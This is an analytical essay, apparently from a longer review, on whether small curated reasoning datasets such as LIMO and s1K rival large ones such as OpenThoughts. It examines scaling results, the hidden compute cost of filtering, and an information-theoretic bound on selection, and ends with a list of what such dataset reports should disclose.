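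Some of the scores from the OpenThoughts run look wrong. The model's AIME score tripled, but its score on elementary-school mathematics fell from 56.7% before training to 39.0% after. Its MATH500 score barely changed, from 79.4% to 80.6%, and its GPQA Diamond score fell from 48.0% to 42.9%.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), who made the dataset, got much better results from it. The first version of their paper, *Open Thoughts*, reports that OpenThinker-32B, which they trained on this data, averages 83.7% over AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023. On the same three tests, the model that Ye and colleagues trained on the dataset averages 70.4%, and LIMO averages 85.1%. LIMO therefore leads Ye and colleagues' version by about 15 points and OpenThinker-32B by 1.4.

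There are several possible reasons for the discrepancy.

- Training settings: Ye and colleagues chose a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for LIMO, but they don't give the settings for the OpenThoughts run. When Guha and colleagues trained a smaller model, they used a learning rate eight times as high for their largest datasets as for their smallest, after searching for good values at each size. A recipe that suits 800 examples may not suit 114,000.
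- Length limit: LIMO's traces all fit within 16,384 tokens. If the same limit applied to the OpenThoughts data, it may have cut the endings off some traces, and cutting traces short did great damage to an s1 model.
- Answer extraction: some grading programs miss final answers in an unfamiliar layout. Guha and colleagues graded one 7-billion-parameter model with two such programs and got 55.0% and 82.2% on MATH500.

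The third explanation would account for the odd drop on easy questions, since a model that has learned to solve AIME problems is unlikely to have forgotten primary-school arithmetic. Ye and colleagues instead suggest that the larger dataset's problems were poorly focused.

In the common test, OpenThinker-32B beat the first LIMO model by 10.4 points. The revised LIMO model would probably have closed most of that gap, because it scored about 10 points higher than the first when Xiao and colleagues tested both. So 800 selected examples probably do about as well as 114,000 on competition mathematics. This strongly supports the first claim, that a small set is enough for a large gain, but gives much weaker support to "less is more". The ten tests also include no programming, which accounts for 20,000 of the larger dataset's examples.

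The abstract of the LIMO paper also contrasts the model with earlier ones that scored 6.5% on AIME 2024. That figure comes from training on 100,000 random examples from NuminaMath, whose solutions are ordinary worked answers without exploration. The starting model scored 16.5%, so this training made it worse. The drop is evidence about the type of response more than the number of examples.

### LIMO's own size curve

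Ye and colleagues also varied the size of their own dataset. They trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 problems in LIMO-Pool, using the same ranking that had produced the 800-problem set.

| Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| 1,200 | 64.2 | 95.4 |
| 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

The first 400 examples raised the AIME score by 41 points, and the next 1,600 raised it by 12. The group describes an early plateau beyond 800 examples, which fits MATH500, where the model had almost no room left to improve. AIME scores kept rising, by 5.8 points from 400 to 800 examples and by 6.3 from 800 to 2,000, or 4.8 points per doubling of the data.

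Accuracy rose unevenly with dataset size. Going from 800 to 1,200 examples added one correct answer in 120 attempts. Most of the later gain came between 1,200 and 1,600, since the group reports only a minimal improvement after that. With so few test questions, both the small gain and the larger one could be noise.

The 2,000 examples are 94% of LIMO-Pool, and the ones added to the top 800 are those the selection rule ranked lower. Training on all 2,000 gave a better model than training on the top 800. If the gain is real, the final selection step apparently discarded useful data, and the case for a small dataset would rest on the earlier difficulty filters.

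### From 12,000 to 1.2 million examples

OpenThoughts tests a single recipe over the widest range of dataset sizes. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on parts of OpenThoughts3, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The 12,000 examples in the table are a random sample of the complete traces in the finished dataset.

| Test | Starting model (%) | 12,000 (%) | 100,000 (%) | 1.2 million (%) |
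|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | 36.2 | 40.7 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

The nearest comparison trained on a thousand examples is s1.1-7B, which Hochlehnert and colleagues measured at 19.0% on AIME 2024. At this model size, a thousand examples gave only a small part of the improvement that larger datasets can bring.

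AIME scores rose by about 22 points per tenfold increase in data between 12,000 and 100,000 examples, and by about 14 points per tenfold increase after that. MATH500 scores had almost stopped improving by 100,000 examples. LiveCodeBench scores hardly changed until the last increase in dataset size, when they rose by 21 points. Guha and colleagues saw similar dips and jumps elsewhere, and variation between repeated training and testing runs on the same data did not fully explain them.

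The two larger runs used the same batch size and number of epochs, so the model trained on 1.2 million examples also received about 12 times as many updates as the one trained on 100,000. Training on the 100,000 examples for 12 times as many epochs would help show how much of the gain came from new text. The larger dataset also has fewer new questions than its size suggests, since the recipe collects 16 answers to each question.

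Training did not improve scores on one test, the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists wrote to be extremely hard. The model scored 12.7% before training and 10.2% after training on 1.2 million examples.

The curve also appears outside Qwen. Training on the same 100,000 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores by 32 points on AIME 2024 and 41 points on MATH500, though it started from lower scores than Qwen.

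Larger datasets did not always do better, however. The same Qwen model scored 29.3% on AIME 2024 after training on OpenThoughts-114k, the project's first large dataset, a lower score than it reached with 12,000 examples from the third dataset. It scored 28.3% after training on AM, a set of 1.4 million examples from another group. The third dataset's newer recipe differs in its question sources, its teacher and possibly the length of its traces, any of which could explain its advantage. Guha and colleagues also found that their improved recipe gave gains at sizes from 316 to 31,600 examples. The benefits of better data and more data therefore seem to add to each other.

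### Which questions need more data

Sun and colleagues looked for the questions that account for these gains. They sorted the 30 AIME 2024 questions into four tiers according to which models could solve them:

- Easy: 4 questions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves more than half the time without further training
- Medium: 10 questions that models trained on small reasoning sets solve more than half the time
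- Extremely hard: 4 questions with accuracy below 10% across models
- Hard: the remaining 12

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on between 100 and 20,000 mathematics examples with correct traces by R1. The table gives average accuracy.

| Examples | All questions (%) | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
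| 200 | 31.3 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 45.0 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 55.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 |
| 2,000 | 59.6 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 |
| 5,000 | 62.9 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 |
| 10,000 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 |
| 20,000 | 63.8 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 |

The first thousand examples were enough for the medium questions, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the improvement up to that point. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the overall score rose by another 11 points, and the hard questions accounted for 9.5 of them. Scores on the extremely hard questions stayed at or near zero throughout.

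Part of this pattern is inevitable, because the group defined medium questions as those that models trained on small datasets can solve. But the group used LIMO and s1.1 to set that boundary and drew its own training sets from a different pool, so the result isn't wholly circular. The group also found a similar pattern on AIME 2025.

The runs with very few examples probably had too little training as well as too little data. At five epochs and a batch size of 32, a hundred examples give about 16 updates, and the model ended up worse than it started. Ye and colleagues got 57.5% by training on 400 examples for 15 epochs, which is more than training on 500 examples gave here.

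Sun and colleagues explain the slow progress on hard questions by the number of steps in a solution. If step i succeeds with probability sᵢ and the steps are independent, the whole solution succeeds with probability

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ.

If a solution has six steps, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 90% raises the success rate of the whole solution from 26% to 53%. This is close to the improvement on hard questions between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The group tested this explanation by splitting a geometry problem into four parts. LIMO solved each of the first three parts in at least seven of eight attempts, but it solved the last part only twice and the full problem once. QwQ-32B, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, solved the last part seven times and the full problem six times.

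Results from repeated attempts also fit this explanation. LIMO solved about 88% of the questions at least once in eight attempts and R1 solved 90%, although their average scores were 53.8% and 78.8%. As the training set grew from 2,000 to 20,000 examples, the share of questions solved at least once stayed around 80%. The extra examples seem mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

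The group also says accuracy on hard questions levels off at about 65%. This claim rests on one model, OpenThinker2-32B, which scored 64.6% after about a million examples. The group's own runs peaked at 52.1%, and the drop to 49.0% at 20,000 examples amounts to only three answers out of 96. R1, the teacher, scored 78.1% on the same questions, so its students may be approaching the limit of what they can learn from it. On the extremely hard questions R1 scored only 9.4%, so its traces can hardly teach students to solve them.

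### Curation compared with more examples

Sun and colleagues then tested whether choosing a better thousand examples could replace adding data. For each hard AIME question, they used embeddings to find the 90 most similar questions in their pool, which gave a training set of about a thousand. The model trained on this set scored 33.6% on the hard questions, compared with 28.4% for the model trained on the ordinary set of a thousand. Doubling the ordinary set to 2,000 raised the score to 38.5%, a gain of 10 points according to the results table, though the paper's text gives the gain as 7. Doubling the data therefore helped more than choosing examples for their similarity to the test questions, which no legitimate selection method could do.

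A second experiment selected examples for similarity to both the medium and the hard questions, and also for dissimilarity. The group trained four models on each set.

| Set of 1,000 | AIME 2024 (%) | Standard deviation over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the test | 56.0 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 1.5 |
| Dissimilar to the test | 49.6 | 2.2 |

The group stresses that the set of questions similar to the test gained almost nothing. The dissimilar set, however, lost 6 points, which is a large difference for this many runs.

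The group calls the ordinary set random, but it had already passed several filters. Its traces all led to correct answers, it drew equally from seven areas of mathematics, and, according to the settings listed with the results, it consisted of the longest traces available. The experiment therefore compares one kind of curation with another. A thousand examples chosen purely at random might have scored lower, which would leave more room for a gain from selection.

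Sets restricted to one area of mathematics scored between 51.0% (calculus) and 58.6% (geometry). The geometry set did slightly better than the mixed one, so a model doesn't need a variety of subjects to get most of the gain. The 7.6-point spread between the best and worst subjects is about twice what doubling the ordinary set added to the overall score, though the group treats the spread as marginal.

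### Pools where size made little difference

Three experiments from 2026 designed to test selection also allow a rough estimate of the effect of dataset size, which is small in all three.

| Experiment | Increase in data | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos: Greek reasoning traces | Random 15,607 to all 62,562 | 0.5 |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues: instruction data, three models | Random subset to all 90,000 | −0.9, −0.6 and 0.4 |
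| Jin and colleagues: medical questions | Random 250 to random 2,000 | 1.3 |

In the first experiment, the starting model already reasoned at length, so it gained little from more traces. The instruction data, with its mostly short answers, resembles the Stack Exchange data on which LIMA's grades stayed flat as the dataset grew.

The medical result is more surprising, because those examples had long traces from R1 and the student was an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An eightfold increase in examples raised the medical score by 1.3 points, whereas a tenfold increase from 200 to 2,000 raised Sun's AIME score by 28. Medical multiple-choice questions depend heavily on facts, and a model that hasn't learned a drug's side effects can't work them out by checking its reasoning. AIME problems require less specialist knowledge but more steps, so improvements in the reliability of each step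 compound.

The benefit of a larger dataset also depends on the size of the student. Sun and colleagues reached 66.7% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model and 10,000 mathematics examples. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a hundred times as many examples, scored only 5 points higher on the same test. The 7-billion-parameter model in the OpenThoughts experiments gained 35 points from a similar increase. The datasets and teachers differ, but the results agree with the other evidence that small students need far more demonstrations.

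## What the example count leaves out

An example count includes only the examples in the final training run. Before that run, a team collects candidate questions, has models attempt and grade them, pays for reasoning traces it mostly discards, and trains several models to choose a recipe. The count also leaves out the earlier training of the teacher and the starting model. People conclude from a small count that good reasoning models are cheap to make and that the reasoning ability was already in the starting model. These omissions affect the two conclusions to different degrees.

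### A ledger for three datasets

The table counts the examples in each set. Where a paper gives no total, the count is a lower bound calculated from what the paper does report.

| | LIMA | s1K | LIMO, 800-example version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Not stated; wikiHow alone has over 240,000 articles | 59,029 | "Tens of millions" |
| Responses written for the dataset | 200, by hand | 54,116, by Gemini | At least 12,750, by three teachers |
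| Responses discarded | Not stated | About 53,000 | At least 11,950 |
| Model attempts to test difficulty | 0 | Up to 103,162 | At least 10 million |
| Model gradings of candidates | 0 | Up to 103,162, plus checks of Gemini's answers | Not stated |
| Hours of human work | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Training runs reported, for any purpose | At least 8 | At least 8 | At least 20 |
| Tokens processed in the final run (millions) | 11 | 23 | 133 |
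| Teacher's own training | No model as teacher | Not stated | R1: reinforcement learning on millions of samples; its distilled version: 800,000 examples |

This table understates the effort behind LIMA because most of it was human labour. Zhou and colleagues call the writing "laborious" but don't say how long it took. Their 200 answers average 334 tokens, or about 50,000 words in total. At 500 finished words an hour, writing them would take 100 hours. The votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit also represent a great deal of human judgement, which the researchers got for free.

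For s1K, Muennighoff and colleagues emphasise that the final run took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or 7 GPU-hours. The five runs in their data ablation took about 422 GPU-hours, nearly all of them for the run on the full pool. They also mention a model trained on Claude 3.7 traces but don't report its scores. None of the three groups says how many runs it made before settling on a recipe.

The last row matters most for LIMO. One of the three teachers used to build its 800-example set also served as the second difficulty filter, and that model had been fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from R1, a thousand times as many as LIMO's set contains.

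### Which stages covered the whole pool

A filter costs more to run when more candidates reach it. For s1K, the expensive stages ran on nearly the whole pool, because Gemini wrote the traces and the Qwen models attempted the questions before any large cut.

Running the difficulty filter earlier would have avoided generating about half of the traces. The filter used only the questions and reference solutions, so it could have run before Gemini generated anything, and it removed 53% of the questions it was applied to. But the group would then have had no full pool to train on for comparison.

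For LIMO, Ye and colleagues ran 32 attempts on every problem that passed the first filter, but they don't report how many problems that was. The 2,125 problems that also passed the second filter account for 68,000 attempts, but that lower bound is far too low. If 1% of 10 million problems had passed the first filter, the second would have taken 3.2 million attempts.

The first filter made up to four attempts at every problem in the pool. If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million problems, the filter made at least 10 million attempts. This estimate depends on the phrase being accurate, and the sources with known sizes contain fewer than a million problems. Even a pool of one million would have required about 15 times as many attempts as the 68,000.

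### Selection compared with training

Counting arithmetic operations makes these stages comparable. By a standard approximation, a model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to read or write one token and about 6N to train on one. The following estimates apply this approximation to s1K.

| Step | Tokens (millions) | Operations (10¹⁸) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's traces | 200 | 12.8 | Gemini uses 32 billion parameters per token |
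| Attempts by the two Qwen models | 76 | 3.0 | 737 tokens per attempt, the average that Xiao and colleagues measured on a mathematics competition |
| Final training run, five epochs | 23.5 | 4.5 | – |

On these assumptions, the final run accounts for less than a quarter of the total, even before counting Claude's work. For LIMO the share is probably much smaller. LIMO's training took about 26 × 10¹⁸ operations. The first filter alone would have taken more than that if its 10 million or more attempts averaged over 180 tokens. So would the 68,000 attempts on the retained problems if they averaged over 5,900 tokens, and the traces in the final set average 11,084.

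A random subset of a thousand questions needs only a thousand traces and no attempts or gradings. The s1 ablation therefore compared two sets of equal size that took very different amounts of work to build. For the total in the table, the group could have made traces for about 5,500 random questions and trained on all of them.

The published scores allow a rough guess at the result. The random thousand scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, and the full pool scored 53.3%. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of examples, 5,500 random examples would give about 44%, below the 50% for s1K. But if Gemini uses ten times as many parameters per token, the same budget would cover about 23,500 random examples, and the expected score would rise to 50%. So whether selection was worthwhile depends on the size of the teacher model. The guess also relies on only one training run for each of the two scores,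 and nobody has trained a random subset with the same total budget as s1K.

The case for filtering is clearer for a team that already has traces for the whole pool. The attempts then take about two-thirds as much compute as a training run on a thousand examples, which is far less than a run on the full pool. If training on the small set works nearly as well, filtering saves many times the compute it uses.

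### Methods that charge for selection

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, put both costs into a single budget. Let S be the chosen subset of a pool D, C_T(S) the cost of training on it, and C_v(x) the cost of scoring example x. The aim is to find the subset that gives the best model subject to

C_T(S) + Σ C_v(x) ≤ K,

where the sum runs over the whole pool, because a method has to score an example before it can reject it. Most selection papers instead limit only the size of S, which makes scoring free.

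One study trained more than 600 Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on instruction data, comparing random selection with four methods that require very different amounts of compute. The pool contained about 100 million tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on all of it once takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Method | What it scores | Cost of scoring the pool (operations) |
|---|---|---|
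| BM25 | Words shared with examples of the target task | 10⁸ |
| Embed | Similarity of embeddings from a small model | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Perplexity | How well a language model fine-tuned on the target task predicts the text | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| LESS | Whether training on the example would change the parameters in a way that helps on the target task | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ |

LESS gave the best models when the compute budget covered only training. When the budget also covered selection, LESS could hardly win at 7 billion parameters, because scoring the pool took nearly twice as much compute as training on all of it. The two methods that needed little compute for selection did best at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS overtook them only at 70 billion, when a 7-billion-parameter model still did the scoring.

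Yin and Rush extrapolate from their fitted curves to estimate that the trained model should be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity to be worthwhile, and about 10 times as large for LESS. The larger of the two Qwen models that filtered s1K was the same size as the model trained on it. The comparison is loose, because Yin and Rush's experiments used ordinary instruction data and tested general knowledge, broad reasoning and instruction following. They also didn't count the writing of the responses, which makes up most of the estimate for s1K.

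A selection method that takes a lot of compute can still be worthwhile if that compute is shared across many models. In the same experiments, LESS matched the best low-compute alternatives when the group divided its compute over 10 target tasks, and beat them at 20. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, likewise holds that compute-heavy selection makes sense only if enough later training benefits from it.

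*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) argues that the best subset depends on the compute budget, and optimises both which examples to use and how many. The budget covers only the training steps on the chosen data. An estimate of total compute would also have to include the search for the subset, which works by evaluating trained models.

A limit on the number of examples can leave out most of the training, as the selection rule by Jin and colleagues shows. The rule needs a model that has already been fine-tuned. For the medical pool, that model had been trained for 7,340 updates, more than 20 times the roughly 310 needed to train on the thousand selected examples. A model with less training also gave reasonable results, but a heavily undertrained one did worse. Sometimes a suitable model is free to download.

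### How much information a choice can carry

The effort behind a selection can be enormous while the selection itself carries little information. Suppose two people both have the 59,029 examples in the s1 pool, and one wants to tell the other which thousand to use. The number of possible subsets is the binomial coefficient C(59,029, 1,000), so the message needs at most

log₂ C(59,029, 1,000) ≈ 7,300 bits,

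where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is about 900 bytes, or 7.3 bits per chosen example. Whatever the filters found out about the pool, no more than this can reach the trained model through the choice of examples.

The same calculation applies to each filter. The difficulty filter reduced 51,581 questions to 24,496. Knowing that all thousand selected examples come from the smaller group rules out many subsets and provides about 1,100 bits of information, or roughly one bit per example. Running the filter took about 100,000 attempts and as many gradings. If the 384 examples from favoured sources skipped the filter, the total falls to about 660 bits.

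LIMO's choice of the top 800 of 2,125 problems can carry about 2,000 bits of information. Choosing 800 from tens of millions can carry 12,000 to 15,000 bits, plus a few bits per problem for picking one of several solutions.

The traces can carry far more information than the choice of examples, which accounts for about 7,300 bits. The number of bits needed to encode the traces with the starting model measures how much of the text is new to it. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1 takes none. The 4.7 million tokens in s1K would take as few as 7,300 bits only if the model gave each one a probability of about 99.9%. At an assumed half a bit per token, they take about 2.4 million bits, more than 300 times as many as the choice of examples.

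Selection can still have a large effect, because the bound limits how much information a choice adds to a known pool, not how much the choice affects training. For example, if half the traces in a pool are excellent and half are random characters, it takes one bit to say which half to use, but training works only with the excellent half.

The bit count also doesn't measure how much of the information is useful. Specifying a thousand examples picked at random takes the same 7,300 bits. The selection of s1K relied partly on random draws, so some of its bits carry no useful information either. Most of the bits in a trace also record incidental details, such as which of two equivalent phrases Gemini used. Both 7,300 and 2.4 million are therefore upper limits on the useful information.

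Finally, the bound does not account for how the pool was built. The choice of 16 source datasets and of Gemini as the teacher had already determined what any subset could contain.

### Fine-tuning as a short program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same unit for task complexity, the measure of program length on which they base their version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. To measure a small training set, they build a program that contains the data, compressed using the model.

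1. The current model encodes the first batch of training text, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for each token.
2. The model trains on that batch.
3. The updated model encodes the next batch, which usually costs less if the first taught it something relevant.
4. At run time, the program decodes each batch with the same sequence of models, repeats the training, and then answers the test questions.

The program's length is roughly the total length of the encoded examples plus a small amount of code. A thousand similar examples therefore add less to the length than a thousand examples that the model predicts poorly each time. Other programs store a compressed prompt or a small set of added parameters.

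Very short programs can improve a model's scores substantially. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A 4,358-bit program raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

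Both programs are shorter than the 7,300 bits needed to pick s1K out of its pool. A few thousand well-chosen bits can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal, so a selection's small size is no reason to dismiss it. However, GSM8K is much easier than AIME, and the researchers searched many settings for programs that scored well.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the length of the final program. They explicitly leave out the procedure that found it, so ten million filtering attempts would add nothing to the length. Their figures are upper limits, because no algorithm can compute the shortest length in general and they can't prove that any program is the shortest.

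On this scale, s1K is a program of about 300 kilobytes at half a bit per token, or 600 at one bit. The example count doesn't reflect this size or how much it depends on the starting model. The pretrained version of Olmo3-7B kept improving on GSM8K up to a program length of 5 million bits, while length made little difference beyond 10,000 bits for the version with further training. The researchers note that some of this difference may come from including GSM8K's training data in the further training.

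s1K and LIMO both start from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through training as an assistant. A small set that works on this model shows that little was missing after that training. It doesn't show that pretraining had supplied the rest. LIMA avoids this problem because it starts from a model straight out of pretraining.

### Which entries bear on latent ability

Defenders of the elicitation view can reasonably reply to this accounting of filtering effort that filtering is done once and affects the model only through the examples it selects. The 53,000 discarded Gemini traces changed no parameter in the final model. If a random draw had produced the same examples as s1K, training on them would have had the same effect.

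Similarly, a burglar may need thousands of attempts to find a safe's combination, but the combination is only a few digits long and the money was in the safe from the start. The number of attempts measures how hard the combination was to find.

The reply is right about the filters, but it doesn't cover the entries that supply the text itself.

| Entry | Claim that the method is cheap | Claim that the ability was already there |
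|---|---|---|
| Candidates, attempts, gradings and discarded responses | Weakens it | Almost no effect |
| Development runs | Weakens it | Matters only if test scores guided the choices |
| Token volume | Weakens it slightly | Weakens it |
| Responses written by people | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Teacher's own training | Weakens it, unless the teacher would exist anyway | Weakens it |
| Starting model's training as an assistant | Weakens it, unless the model would exist anyway | Leaves open whether the ability came from pretraining |

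The traces contain results of the teacher's training, which weakens the claim that the student's ability was latent. A student that picks up R1's habits of checking its work and changing course has gained something that was hard to discover, even if it can be described briefly. The student has no comparable way to learn from the filters.

Even 600 kilobytes of text can teach working habits but very little new mathematics. This amount of text therefore weakens the claim that the examples taught nothing, but it supports the more modest claim that the starting model supplied most of the mathematical knowledge.

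The selection work doesn't have to be repeated as long as the chosen set keeps working. Anyone can now download s1K and train on it in just 7 GPU-hours. But its filter removed questions that Qwen2.5 models could solve, so a team with a stronger starting model may have to run and grade the attempts again.

### What to disclose

Most of the gaps in the ledger would take a group a few lines to fill while the logs still exist. A report of a small dataset should give:

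- the size of the pool, and how many candidates entered and left each filter, which would settle the largest uncertainty about LIMO
- the number of model attempts, gradings and traces, with their average length and the exact models used, including everything the group later discarded
- the hours people spent writing, reading and choosing, with writing listed separately because it ends up in the training data
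- every training run made before the final one, and which test questions the group looked at while choosing the recipe
- the token volume, the number of epochs, and the starting model's average loss on the chosen responses before training
- each teacher's version and whatever its developer has published about its training, along with the examples each teacher supplied
- the starting model's exact version and any training it received after pretraining
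- the pool itself, or at least several random subsets of the same size with the same teacher's traces
- the score of a random subset that cost as much in total as the curated one, as well as one with the same number of examples.

The starting model's loss on the dataset is the missing measurement that takes the least computation. It requires reading the dataset once without changing any parameters, which for s1K would take about one-fifteenth of the computation in the final training run. Multiplying the average loss per token by the number of tokens gives the dataset's size in bits, so readers could compare a thousand short answers with a thousand long traces on the same scale.
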